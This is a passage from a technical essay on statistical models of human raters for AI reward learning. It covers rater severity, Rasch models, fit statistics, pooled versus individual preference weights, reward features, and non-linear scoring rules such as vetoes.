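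The method failed badly with some other reward models. These tests used HelpSteer2, a dataset that doesn't identify its raters, so Raj treated each of its five scales (such as coherence and verbosity) as a rater. With reward models trained to predict coherence, shrinkage reduced the error on coherence by 42 per cent for a model built on Phi-3 but increased it by 171 per cent for one built on Llama-3-8B and by 110 per cent for one built on Yi-1.5-34B. The two failing models gave nearly the same score to every answer, and a slope can't be estimated reliably from a predictor that hardly varies. Raj doesn't claim that this caused the failures. The failures show that the method's performance depends on the reward model, but they aren't evidence about human raters. On PRISM and PluriHarms, the method reduced the error with all three reward models Raj tried.

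### Why the predicted choices stay the same

Giving each rater a separate line did not improve predictions of which answer a person prefers. The reward model picked the preferred answer in 68.34 per cent of the test pairs with both the common line and the shrunken lines. The accuracy was the same because a line with a positive slope always gives a higher predicted score to the answer that the reward model rates higher. Only one person's shrunken slope was negative, and it didn't change the accuracy.

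The lines can still change how confident a prediction is. Raj measured this with a loss that penalises confident mistakes, and it improved by 5.7 per cent on average, though the typical pair hardly changed. He attributes the gain to a minority of people with unusual offsets. But the offset cancels when one person compares two answers:

(offset + slope × quality of X) − (offset + slope × quality of Y) = slope × (quality of X − quality of Y)

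The improvement must therefore come from the slopes. Asking people to choose between answers instead of scoring them also has an advantage: severity cancels out, so it cannot affect the result.

Raj also retrained two language models on preferences relabelled with the corrected rewards. Accuracy on pairs from people not in the training data rose by 8.8 percentage points for one model and 12.9 for the other. The lines don't change the order of a person's answers, so relabelling with the uncorrected rewards would have picked the same winners. The gain therefore probably comes from the relabelling rather than the individual lines.

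Raj tested where the improvement in predicted scores came from by scrambling the reward model's estimates so that they carried no information about the answers. The gain from offsets remained. With the real estimates, adjusting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46 per cent, adjusting only the slopes reduced it by 0.74 per cent, and adjusting both reduced it by 8.58 per cent. So knowing each person's average score, and nothing about the answers, is enough to get nearly nine-tenths of the improvement.

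This shows that some people give higher scores than others, which would be true even if everyone wanted the same things from an AI system. It is no evidence that the raters have different scoring rules. The slopes do require information about the answers, but a person's slope can be low because that person avoids the ends of the scale. Raj proposes treating differences in offset and slope as a form of pluralism that AI developers should respect. That may be reasonable for interpreting scores, but these differences give little information about what different people value.

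Models of choices can also include a slope for each rater. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) multiplies the reward by a scale that depends on the rater's characteristics. A rater with a scale of zero chooses at random, and one with a negative scale tends to pick the answer with the lower reward. The paper describes such raters as non-expert or even adversarial, but someone who sincerely wants the opposite of what most people want would also have a negative scale.

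### Rasch models

Educational testing has an older method for separating severity from quality. In the basic Rasch model, the chance that someone answers a test question correctly depends on the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. The many-facet version adds the severity of the rater. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied it to summaries of news articles that OpenAI had collected ratings for. Fifteen trained raters had scored the summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The equation is:

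log(chance of score k ÷ chance of score k − 1) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold

Each summary has a quality, each dimension has a difficulty (high scores may be harder to get on coverage than on coherence), and each rater has a severity and a threshold for each step up the scale. These terms are measured in logits. If the terms other than severity add up to 1, a rater with a severity of 0 is 2.7 times as likely to give the higher of two adjacent scores as the lower, and a rater with a severity of 1 is equally likely to give either.

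This model allows the step from 3 to 4 to mean something different from the step from 6 to 7, whereas a straight line treats them as the same. The thresholds also reveal centrality, a tendency to stay in the middle of the scale. Suppose a summary is rated on a three-point scale and its quality, after subtracting difficulty and severity, is 1. A rater with thresholds of −3 and 3 gives it the middle score 87 per cent of the time, while a rater with thresholds of −0.5 and 0.5 does so 35 per cent of the time and usually gives the top score. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish therefore measure centrality by the standard deviation of a rater's thresholds, where a large value indicates a preference for the middle.

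To separate severity from quality, the model needs raters whose work overlaps, which PRISM mostly lacks. The separation matters because raters with similar average scores can differ in severity. In a language-testing example from the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), Thomas Eckes analysed 18 raters who scored essays from 2 to 5. Raters 10 and 14 had average scores of 3.48 and 3.45, but after the model allowed for the quality of the essays each had received, their averages were 3.94 and 3.15. Rater 10 was fairly lenient but had weak essays, while rater 14 was severe and had better ones. Despite extensive training, the raters' severities spanned about a third of the range of the writers' abilities.

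In the OpenAI data, raters 4, 10 and 12 were mostly severe, and raters 2, 6 and 8 were mostly lenient. Rater 10 also stood out for favoring the middle of the scale (centrality). The summaries came from 19 sources, including language models of different sizes and human writers. By raw average, the best language model was T5, which was trained on example summaries, followed by another model trained in a similar way. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both of them and above the human writers.

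Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw averages can lead developers to choose the wrong system. The new ranking only weakly supports this, because they fitted a separate model to each source. A rater's estimated severity could then differ between sources, and the models' quality scales have no obvious common zero point. They tried to include the source in a single model but couldn't estimate it. They report that most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on. In that design, a harsh rater lowers every source's average by a similar amount, so correcting for severity alone shouldn't change the ranking much. They describe the study as a proof of concept, and it is more useful for finding unusual raters than for re-evaluating the summaries.

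### Finding erratic raters

A Rasch model gives an expected score for each rating and an expected amount of variation around it. Comparing these with the actual ratings produces two measures of how erratic a rater is:

outfit = average of (squared residual ÷ expected variance)

infit = sum of squared residuals ÷ sum of expected variances

Infit and outfit should both be close to 1. Higher values mean the rater's scores are less predictable than the model implies. Outfit reacts strongly to a single surprising score, whereas infit reflects a general pattern. Suppose a rater's scores for four summaries miss the expected scores by 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 point. The expected variances are 0.5 for the first three summaries and 0.1 for the fourth, which is so good that almost everyone gives it top marks. The outfit is 2.9 and the infit is 1.1, so the rater looks ordinary apart from one odd score, which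 may be a slip.

A common rule accepts values from 0.5 to 1.5, and a stricter one accepts 0.7 to 1.3. In the Council of Europe example, all 18 raters pass the looser rule, but raters 15 and 18 fail the stricter one on outfit. *Winsteps' Diagnosing Misfit*, from the manual for a widely used Rasch program, treats values above 2 as harmful to the measurement. It also notes that the average is usually forced to be near 1. Each rater's values are therefore relative to the other raters, and a pool of equally careless raters could pass.

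Experts disagree about whether low values identify raters who stay in the middle of the scale. According to Winsteps' *Rater misbehavior*, these raters are usually too predictable, which pushes both measures noticeably below 1. But Jin and Eckes (2022) found infit unsuitable for detecting this tendency, called centrality. Infit gave inconsistent results in their tests, and misleading ones when some scoring criteria were much harder than others. The spread of the thresholds measures centrality more directly.

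Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also suggest flagging raters for retraining if they fall in the lowest or highest 2.5 per cent on severity or centrality. With only 15 raters, this rule would nearly always flag the most extreme person at each end, even if all 15 were good.

None of these measures shows why a rater is unpredictable. A high infit is as ambiguous as a low R_s, and an analyst needs repeated ratings to interpret it.

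### When raters don't share one scale of quality

Raj's lines and the Rasch model both assume that every answer has one underlying quality and that raters differ only in how they turn it into a score. If that is true, correcting for severity and scale use recovers the quality. If raters value different things, the estimated quality is a compromise that may suit the majority.

Suppose nine of ten raters reward accuracy, the tenth rewards brevity, and accuracy and brevity are unrelated across the answers. The shared estimate of quality will mostly measure accuracy, so the tenth rater's slope will be close to zero. If that rater has given few scores, shrinkage will pull the slope up towards the average, and the model will predict a liking for accuracy that the rater doesn't have. A Rasch model would probably give the same rater a high infit. Removing the rater would make the remaining data look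 more reliable, but it would also discard the only scores that reflect a different preference.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish checked whether their four dimensions measured one thing and found that scores on them rose and fell together (the average reliability coefficient was 0.85). The raters could still have disagreed about what makes a good summary. A rater who strongly likes a summary overall may give it high marks on all four dimensions, and two raters with opposite tastes could both do so for different summaries.

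A study of ratings of AI-written news summaries offers a clue that the assumption can fail. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted one Rasch model to ratings of 1,600 summaries by three experts and five crowdworkers, and another to language models' ratings of the same summaries. The quality estimates from all eight people had a rank correlation of 0.41 with those from the larger language models, compared with 0.69 for the three experts alone. Correcting for severity evidently didn't make the pooled estimates equivalent to the experts'. The crowdworkers may have valued different things, or they may just have been noisier.

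Severity may also depend on what is being rated. A person might be strict about facts and relaxed about style, and a single severity figure would average the two. An analyst can add a term for each combination of rater and dimension, as Cong and colleagues did in one of their checks. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) found that the severity of nine language models rating hate speech varied with the question and with the group that a comment targeted. High agreement also doesn't prove that a scale works. The models agreed well on whether comments called for violence, but the thresholds for that question were out of order, so a higher answer didn't consistently require a more hateful comment.

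Standard Rasch models also treat severity as fixed over time. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) relaxes this assumption because raters may become harsher or more lenient as they work, and what they have just rated may affect the next score. Sachdeva and Boudol would resist adding terms merely to improve the fit. In the Rasch tradition they follow, poor fit is information about the raters, the questions or the concept being measured, and changing the model could hide it. When people rate AI outputs, poor fit may mean that they want different things, which an analyst can investigate by giving each rater separate weights for several qualities.

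## Preference data: the qualities each rater rewards

To find out what a person wants from an AI system, an analyst has to estimate how much that person rewards qualities such as accuracy and brevity. Most published regressions of this kind pool the raters, so strong but opposite preferences can cancel out in the pooled weight.

### Opposite weights that cancel

Suppose two raters choose between pairs of answers that always differ by one unit in accuracy and one unit in brevity. Both raters give accuracy a weight of 1. Rater 1 gives brevity a weight of 2, and rater 2 gives it a weight of −2. With these invented weights, the logistic formula gives the following chances of picking the more accurate answer:

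| Type of pair | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Both pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The more accurate answer is shorter | 95% | 27% | 61% |
| The more accurate answer is longer | 27% | 95% | 61% |

If each rater judges equal numbers of both types, the pooled weight on brevity is zero. Length matters to each rater twice as much as accuracy does, but an analyst who saw only the pooled weight might conclude that they don't care about it. Pooling also shrinks the logistic weight on accuracy from 1 to 0.45, because the disagreement about brevity acts like noise.

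The pooled model always predicts that a rater will pick the more accurate answer, and it is right 61 per cent of the time. Separate models predict that rater 1 will pick the shorter answer and rater 2 the longer one, and they are right 84 per cent of the time. A pooled weight near zero can therefore mean either that no raters care about a quality or that they disagree about it. To tell which, the analyst needs to know how much the weight varies between raters.

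### Measuring qualities in text

Before fitting such a regression, analysts have to turn the text of each answer into cues. A program can count words, but qualities such as clarity and accuracy are harder to measure. Analysts have used human annotators, language models that score each answer, and programs that find recurring differences between answers.

The meaning of a weight depends on how the features are obtained. If human annotators label them, the weight on factual errors is the change in score associated with an error the annotators noticed. If a language model labels them, it is the change associated with an error the model labeled, correctly or not. A learned feature is a pattern in numbers computed from the text, and its weight applies to that pattern, whatever name someone later gives it.

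### When annotators and raters share a bias

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers check 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten types of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition and refusal to answer. Most of the texts came from language models. A separate group rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5, so that one person's liking for a text couldn't affect both the error checks and the ratings. Hosking and colleagues averaged the ratings of each text and fitted a lasso regression, which sets small weights to zero.

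Refusals lowered the scores most. Factual errors and inconsistencies with the prompt had much smaller weights. Four types of error had zero weight, but each occurred in fewer than 1 per cent of the texts, so there was almost no evidence about their effect on the scores.

The low weight on factual errors could mean that people care little about facts, or that the raters hadn't noticed the errors. Noise in the cue may also have contributed, since random measurement error pulls a cue's own weight towards zero. Annotators' chance-corrected agreement was 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals.

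To check that annotators were paying attention, the researchers included some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Annotators rightly called these irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, even though neither depends on the prompt. A bad overall impression apparently affected how they judged specific faults.

Hosking and colleagues then tested whether tone has a similar effect. They used hidden instructions to make language models write in either a cautious, uncertain tone or an authoritative one, and separately varied how complex the language was. One group rated the quality of 1,500 new texts, a second marked errors in them, and a third rated their assertiveness and complexity. The researchers also checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error to estimate the true error rates.

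Crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive texts. They reported more errors in the cautious texts than in texts written without a special instruction, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. These comparisons exclude refusals, which the cautious instruction raised from 3.5 to 24 per cent.

Assertiveness also correlated at 0.68 with the quality scores. Assertive texts got higher scores from one group of people and fewer reported errors from another. In data like these, a regression of the scores on the reported errors could make raters appear to penalise factual errors even if none of them had checked any facts. Using separate groups doesn't remove a bias that both groups have. The analyst would need to have specialists check the claims and to include assertiveness as a cue. Hosking and colleagues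 averaged across raters, so the study can't show whether some people resist an assertive tone better than others.

### Cues scored by a language model

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, used a language model to measure many more qualities. They took about 5,200 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, where users pick the better of two answers, and had GPT-4-Turbo score the answers on nearly all of 29 properties. For each property, they recorded only which answer was better, or that the two were equal. They fitted a logistic regression to the users' choices for each type of request, such as advice or creative writing, and did the same with the choices of 32 language models.

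They converted each weight into the chance of choosing an answer that is better on that property and equal on all the others. The averages across types of request for errors were:

| Property | Human users | GPT-4-Turbo | Highest of the other 31 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No severe errors | 62.9% | 76.2% | 65.3% |
| No moderate errors | 52.5% | 58.0% | 55.7% |
| No minor errors | 49.0% | 50.1% | 50.5% |

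Li and colleagues conclude that people are less sensitive to errors than GPT-4-Turbo, but GPT-4-Turbo also decided what counted as an error. If it mistook a correct statement for a severe error, the mistake could affect both the error score and its own choice of answer, but not the human user's choice. This would make GPT-4-Turbo look unusually sensitive. The other 31 models, whose choices were independent of the error scores, all averaged 65.3 per cent or less for severe errors, close to the human figure.

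Pooling may also have made people look less sensitive than the language models, because disagreements among the many users shrink the pooled weights, while each language model was a single judge. The order of the human weights is therefore more informative than their size. People tended to dislike answers in which the model admitted its limits, and they preferred answers that supported opinions they had expressed. Because Li and colleagues treated all the users as one judge, they couldn't test whether individual weights predict choices better than pooled ones.

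A language model's scores may also depend on features that people ignore. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, express the score behind a language model's rating as a multiple of the human preference plus a weighted sum of other features, such as length and formatting. They apply this to overall ratings, but the same algebra works for a single cue. Suppose a model's accuracy score rises by 1 for each point of true accuracy and by 0.5 for each extra unit of length. A rater gives 6 points for each point of true accuracy and doesn't care about length. Apart from a constant, the rater's score is:

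6 × true accuracy = 6 × (model's accuracy score − 0.5 × length) = 6 × model's accuracy score − 3 × length

A regression on the model's accuracy score and length would make this rater seem to dislike long answers. A second rater who gave only 2 points for accuracy would get a length weight of −1. The two would seem to differ in how much they dislike length, although neither cares about it. Using the same language model to score the cues for everyone therefore doesn't make the raters' weights comparable. If people check a sample of the answers, the analyst can estimate the distortion and correct for it.

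### Features learned from the answers

Both regressions tested qualities that the researchers had thought of in advance. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, instead had a program find the ways in which paired answers differ. Their method has three steps:

1. **Extract the features.** An embedding model turns each answer into 1,536 numbers, and the researchers subtract one answer's numbers from the other's. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to rebuild this difference from 32 features, of which only about four are non-zero for a typical pair. A feature's sign indicates which answer has more of it.
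2. **Name the features.** GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the answers. A smaller model then reads 300 other pairs and marks which answer fits the description better. The researchers keep the description only if these marks correlate significantly with the feature.
3. **Estimate the weights.** For each feature, a logistic regression predicts the raters' choices:

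D = constant + β × feature + γ × difference in length

Here D is converted into a probability in the usual way, and β is the feature's weight in standard units. Because each regression includes only one feature, β also includes the effects of other features that tend to occur with that feature, so it is not the effect of changing that feature alone.

The feature names are approximate. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features in a dataset got a description that passed the test, and the mean correlation between features and descriptions was 0.33. Movva and colleagues recommend reading examples before relying on a name. In one dataset, some raters had explained their choices. Of 5,000 explanations, 60 per cent matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33 per cent for four inactive features picked at random.

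The first two steps don't use the raters' choices, so the features describe what a dataset could reveal about preferences. A regression can't estimate how much people want a quality if the paired answers don't differ in it. In PRISM, which used 21 language models, the answers differ mostly in tone and in whether the model engages with the question. In Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers meant to reflect diverse values, and these differ more in content.

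To test how much the features capture, Movva and colleagues fitted a regression to all of them together. They compared it with a regression on the full embeddings and with a reward model trained on the same choices. They measured predictions by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking of the pairs by how likely the first answer is to win. The shares below are the features' gain over guessing, divided by the gain of the other model:

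| Dataset | Features | Full embeddings | Reward model | Share of embeddings' gain | Share of reward model's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 94% | 93% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 89% | 70% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 59% | 30% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 98% | 77% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 80% | 65% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 84% | 67% |

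The average of 67 per cent is relative to a reward model that is far from perfect, so it doesn't mean that the features explain two-thirds of people's choices. Across datasets, the figure ranges from 30 per cent for HH-RLHF, which is about helpfulness and harmlessness, to 93 per cent for Chatbot Arena. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, partly because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is correct. The results therefore provide little evidence about how raters treat errors.

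All these figures are pooled, as are the paper's main findings about what people prefer. On Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowers an answer's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Informal language tends to help on Chatbot Arena and Reddit but hurts in PRISM.

Even a large pooled weight may not reflect what people value. In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowers an answer's chance of winning by 34 points, although three-quarters of the raters describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request. For instance, one user wanted ideas for a formal outfit, and an answer recommended renting clothes to protect the environment. A reward model trained on these choices might also give lower scores to answers that emphasise sustainability when the user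 has asked about it.

Brevity has small effects on Chatbot Arena preferences when votes are pooled across users. In the first version of their paper, Movva and colleagues (2025) list a change of −1 point for brief, direct answers without further explanation and +5 points for terse ones, after controlling for length. As with the two invented raters, pooled numbers can't show whether users are indifferent or divided.

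### Individual weights in Community Alignment

Community Alignment records who made each choice, and many raters judged enough conversations to model separately. Movva and colleagues fitted a regression to each person's choices and estimated how much the true weights vary between people, after allowing for sampling error. The last column below is calculated from their averages and spreads, assuming that the weights follow a normal distribution, as their model does:

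| Feature | Average weight | Standard deviation across raters | Raters with the opposite sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 19% |
| Environmental sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Practical suggestions without ethical or political critique | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Outdoor activities | −0.02 | 0.07 | 39% |

Raters differ most about prose. The average rater prefers lists, but Movva and colleagues report that 18 per cent prefer prose. Outdoor activities have an average weight near zero, and the small spread suggests that hardly anyone cares about them. For brevity, a pooled regression couldn't distinguish such indifference from disagreement between raters.

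To check these spreads, the researchers randomly divided the raters into two groups and estimated the spreads again in each group. Across 31 features, the two sets of estimates had a rank correlation of 0.77. This is good evidence that some qualities divide people more than others, but it doesn't show that any one person's weights are stable, because the two groups contained different people.

They also tested whether individual weights predict new choices. They fitted pooled weights to the half of the raters who had made the fewest judgements. For each of the other raters, they adjusted only the weight on prose, using 1 to 16 of that person's conversations and shrinking the weight towards the pooled one. They then predicted the person's choices in the remaining conversations.

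Individual weights predicted significantly better than pooled ones, and the gain grew with more conversations, but AUC rose by at most 1.1 per cent. One reason may be that a typical feature is active in only about an eighth of the pairs, so a better weight on one feature leaves most predictions unchanged. When only a few conversations were available, choosing ones in which the prose feature was strong gave larger gains. Movva and colleagues adjusted only style because they consider personalising style less risky than personalising politics, which could put people in echo chambers. They note that Community Alignment has too few judgements per person to estimate many individual weights at once.

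A rough calculation suggests how many comparisons would make one person's weight worth interpreting. For a feature in standard units, the standard error of a logistic weight is at least about 2 ÷ √m after m ordinary comparisons. Putting this into the shrinkage formula gives the largest share of the variation in estimated weights that can reflect real differences between raters:

| Comparisons per rater | Prose (true SD 0.42) | Sustainability (true SD 0.22) | Outdoor activities (true SD 0.07) |
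|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 41% | 16% | 2% |
| 50 | 69% | 38% | 6% |
| 200 | 90% | 71% | 20% |

Suppose a rater's 16 comparisons give an estimated weight of +0.30 on prose. The shrunken weight is 0.41 × 0.30 + 0.59 × (−0.37), or about −0.10, so the best guess is still that this person slightly prefers lists. If the same estimate came from 200 comparisons, the shrunken weight would be about +0.23. Sixteen comparisons can improve predictions on average but are too few to establish what a particular rater likes. Even 200 comparisons from a single period wouldn't show whether the weight stays the same over time.

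### Reward features

A developer who wants to adapt an AI system to a new user can seldom ask for 200 comparisons. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, address this by learning features that all raters share and giving each person a separate set of weights. The predicted reward for a person is:

reward = w₁ × feature 1 + w₂ × feature 2 + … + w_d × feature d

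A neural network computes the features from the prompt and the answer. Training adjusts the features and the raters' weights together to make the observed choices as probable as possible, so the data must show which rater made each choice. For a new person, the features stay fixed and a logistic regression estimates only that person's weights. Such models are called low-rank because they replace a table of every person's reward for every answer with d features per answer and d weights per person.

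Barreto and colleagues tested the method on simulated raters. They used about 61,000 pairs of answers that GPT-4 had scored for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. Each of 120 simulated raters had weights on these four scores and always chose the answer with the higher weighted sum. They trained the model only on these choices, so it had to learn its own features. They then adapted it to three new simulated raters, using 10 to 90 comparisons from each, and compared it with a reward model that did not distinguish between raters. They also adapted that reward model to each new rater by retraining either all of it or only its last layer.

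When most of the raters cared about a single score, their choices often agreed. The unadapted reward model already predicted two of the three new users well, and adaptation clearly helped only with the third, whose tastes were the most unusual. The researchers then gave the raters opposing weights, like those of the two invented raters with opposite views on brevity. The unadapted model's predictions fell to chance. Its adapted versions did better than chance but worse than before, while the reward-feature model did about as well as before.

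Given ten comparisons from each of three new users, the reward-feature model also predicted two users' choices better than Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did with the same examples, and it roughly matched them on the third. It had no clear advantage over variational preference learning, an existing method that turns a person's past choices into a summary for the reward model to use. On new choices by raters already in the training data, the two methods' accuracies were 61.6 and 61.5 per cent.

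In a more realistic test, Barreto and colleagues used eight public reward models as raters. They trained on seven and adapted to the eighth, keeping only pairs on which at least three of the eight disagreed with the majority. With enough comparisons, the method matched or outperformed the unadapted reward model in every case. The gains were largest for models with minority preferences.

These experiments show that individual weights can predict much better than pooled ones when raters disagree strongly, but none of the individual raters was a person. The first set of simulated raters followed a weighted sum without noise, and the researchers selected the pairs in the second test for disagreement. Human raters are noisier and may agree more often, so the gain could be much smaller, as it was in Community Alignment.

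Related methods restrict the features or the weights in other ways. Barreto and colleagues describe the compositional preference models that Go and colleagues proposed in 2024. The features in these models are qualities that a language model scores in response to fixed prompts, so each weight applies to a named quality. Also in 2024, Chen and colleagues represented each person by an ideal point and predicted that the person would prefer answers close to it. Each ideal point was a mixture of a few typical ones, so the method can't represent someone whose tastes lie outside the range of those typical points. In 2025, Bose and colleagues proposed LoRe, another low-rank reward model.

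Barreto and colleagues suggest that each learned feature can be interpreted as a criterion that people use. The training procedure doesn't guarantee this, because different features and weights can produce the same predictions. For example, a rater who gives accuracy a weight of 6 and clarity a weight of 2 could equally have a weight of 4 on "accuracy plus clarity" and 2 on "accuracy minus clarity":

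6 × accuracy + 2 × clarity = 4 × (accuracy + clarity) + 2 × (accuracy − clarity)

No amount of choice data could show which pair of features the rater uses. Having few comparisons makes the weights even less certain. With 32 features and ten comparisons, many sets of weights will usually fit every choice, so the set the software returns depends partly on how it searches and when it stops. Those weights may still predict well, but a large weight on feature 7 is not evidence that the person values anything in particular. An analyst can instead compare people by the rewards their models predict for the same answers, because those rewards don't depend on how the features are defined.

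## Tests of whether a weighted sum is adequate

Every rater model described so far adds up weighted scores for an answer's qualities, so enough clarity can always make up for a lack of accuracy. Many raters wouldn't let clarity compensate in this way. A rater who gives the lowest score to any answer containing dangerous advice, however well written, isn't following a weighted sum, though a weighted sum may still predict most of that rater's scores.

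### Forms of non-linearity

A scoring rule can depart from a weighted sum in at least five ways:

| Departure | What the rater does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | Gives a very low score if the answer has one particular fault, whatever its other qualities | Any dangerous medical advice earns the lowest score |
| Threshold | Responds to a quality only up to some level, or only beyond it | An answer must be readable, but extra polish earns nothing |
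| Diminishing returns | Adds less for each further unit of a quality | A second example helps more than a sixth |
| Interaction | Values one quality differently depending on another | A confident tone helps a correct answer and hurts a wrong one |
| Weights that change with the prompt | Rewards a quality for some requests and not for others | Brevity is welcome in a currency conversion but not in advice about a divorce |

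An analyst can handle thresholds and diminishing returns by recoding one cue at a time, for example by replacing an answer's length with its logarithm. The equation is still a weighted sum of the recoded cues. Vetoes, interactions and changing weights need an extra term that combines variables. Recoding clarity alone, for instance, cannot express that clarity stops counting when the facts are wrong.

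Weights that change with the prompt are easy to miss. If a rater rewards brevity in answers to quick factual questions but penalises it just as strongly in advice, a single equation fitted to both can give brevity a weight near zero. The same can happen when an analyst pools two raters with opposite weights.

### A veto behind a correlation of 0.96

Suppose the quality of a set of answers, q, takes the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 equally often. One answer in ten also contains a serious error, and errors are equally common at every level of quality. A perfectly consistent rater gives each answer a score of q, or 1 if it contains a serious error. The best-fitting weighted sum is:

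predicted score = 0.3 + 0.9 × q − 2 × error

Here "error" is 1 if the answer contains a serious error and 0 if it doesn't. The weight of −2 is the average score of answers with a serious error (1) minus the average score of answers without one (3). The weight of 0.9 is also an average, because one more point of quality adds a full point to the score of nine answers in ten and nothing to the tenth.

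| Quality | Correct: rater's score | Correct: prediction | Serious error: rater's score | Serious error: prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.9 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.8 | 1 | 2.8 |

The equation's predictions correlate at 0.96 with the rater's scores, but the equation ranks a polished wrong answer above a plain correct one. It predicts 2.8 for the wrong answer, which the rater scored 1, and 2.1 for the correct answer, which the rater scored 2.

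The correlation is high because only 2 per cent of the answers are both polished and wrong. If p is the share of answers with a serious error, the squared correlation in this example is (1 + p) ÷ (1 + 2p). As errors become rarer, the overall fit improves but the worst prediction gets slightly worse. If 1 per cent of answers have a serious error, the correlation is 0.995 and the prediction for the polished wrong answer is 2.98.

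This matters most if a developer trains a language model on the predicted scores. A change that turned plain correct answers into polished wrong ones would raise the predicted score by 0.7 but lower the rater's actual score by 1. Training could then make polished wrong answers common where they had been rare.

Adding the product of the two cues to the regression solves the problem:

score = q + error − q × error

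The weight on error is now +1. In an equation with a product term, this weight is the effect of an error when q is zero. No answer has a quality of zero, so the positive sign doesn't mean that the rater likes errors. Measuring q from its average of 3 gives an error weight of −2, which is easier to interpret because it is the effect of an error in an answer of average quality.

### Clinicians who used patterns

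Much of the research on non-linear judgement uses Meehl's data on the 29 clinicians. In *Three Models of Clinical Judgment* (1968), Wiggins and Hoffman classed 16 of the 29 as using patterns of cues. Goldberg reached a different result from the same clinicians in 1971, when he compared the weighted sum with a multiplicative model:

score = a × (cue 1)^b × (cue 2)^c

In a multiplicative model, a value near zero on one cue pulls the whole score towards zero, so that value acts somewhat like a veto. *The Devil Rides Again* (Birnbaum, 1973) reports that the weighted sum correlated more highly than the multiplicative model with the ratings of all 29 clinicians. But when Einhorn had 37 people rank imaginary jobs on cues such as income, the multiplicative model did better for 32 of the people.

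A weighted sum may fit a rater's judgments better than one non-linear model but worse than another. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment*, by Ganzach, attributes earlier failures to find non-linearity to a lack of good non-linear models. Ganzach reanalysed Meehl's data with models that include "scatter", which is how widely the scores in a patient's profile spread around the profile's average. Several of these models fitted the clinicians' ratings better than the weighted sum did.

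A linear equation can represent a rater who judges an answer by its weakest quality if it includes scatter, which for two cues is the gap between them. When both cues are on the same scale, the lower value is their average minus half the gap. An answer with 9 for accuracy and 3 for clarity has an average of 6 and a gap of 6, so the lower value is 6 − 3 = 3. An equation with only the two cues, weighted equally, would give this answer the same score as one with 6 for each. Adding the gap as a third cue separates the two answers.

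These findings may seem to conflict with Yntema and Torgerson's ellipse experiment, where the linear model was more accurate than the judgements (0.89 against 0.84) even though the true values came from multiplying cues. By Goldberg's account, those figures describe one person, who had repeatedly seen all 180 cue combinations and learned the right value each time. The linear model did better even though this training gave the person strong reason to follow a non-linear rule.

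Both results can hold because they answer different questions. Wiggins and Hoffman asked how clinicians combined the cues, whereas Yntema and Torgerson's comparison shows how leaving non-linear combinations out of a model affects its accuracy. Little accuracy was lost for the ellipses, where a weighted sum accounts for 94 per cent of the variation in the true values when the levels of each cue are numbered from 1. The person's inconsistency reduced accuracy more than the missing products did.

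The patterns added little to the clinicians' accuracy. The correlation between residuals, C, averaged only 0.08. It was positive in six of the seven groups of patients, so the clinicians' departures from a weighted sum reflected some knowledge. Goldberg thought this made the models' greater accuracy even more remarkable.

This reconciliation requires a criterion. If the purpose is to learn what a rater wants from an AI system, a pattern in their scores matters even when it doesn't improve accuracy. For example, a refusal to accept any dangerous advice may be the most important part of a rater's scoring rule.

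### Why a high correlation is weak evidence

Birnbaum showed that a wrong model can correlate more highly with judgements than the right one does, even when the judgements contain no noise. He invented two sets of ratings. In the first, a clinician rates neuroticism from two test scores. These are 12 of the 24 ratings:

| Second test score | First score 1 | First score 4 | First score 6 | First score 8 |
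|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 24 | 30 | 36 |
| 2 | 20 | 26 | 30 | 34 |
| 3 | 25 | 28 | 30 | 32 |

Raising the second score from 1 to 3 raises the rating by 10 points when the first score is 1, doesn't change it when the first score is 6, and lowers it by 4 points when the first score is 8. A weighted sum can't represent this reversal. The best-fitting sum gives the second score a weight of 1.5, so raising that score always raises the predicted rating. Its predictions still have a correlation of 0.930 with the actual ratings.

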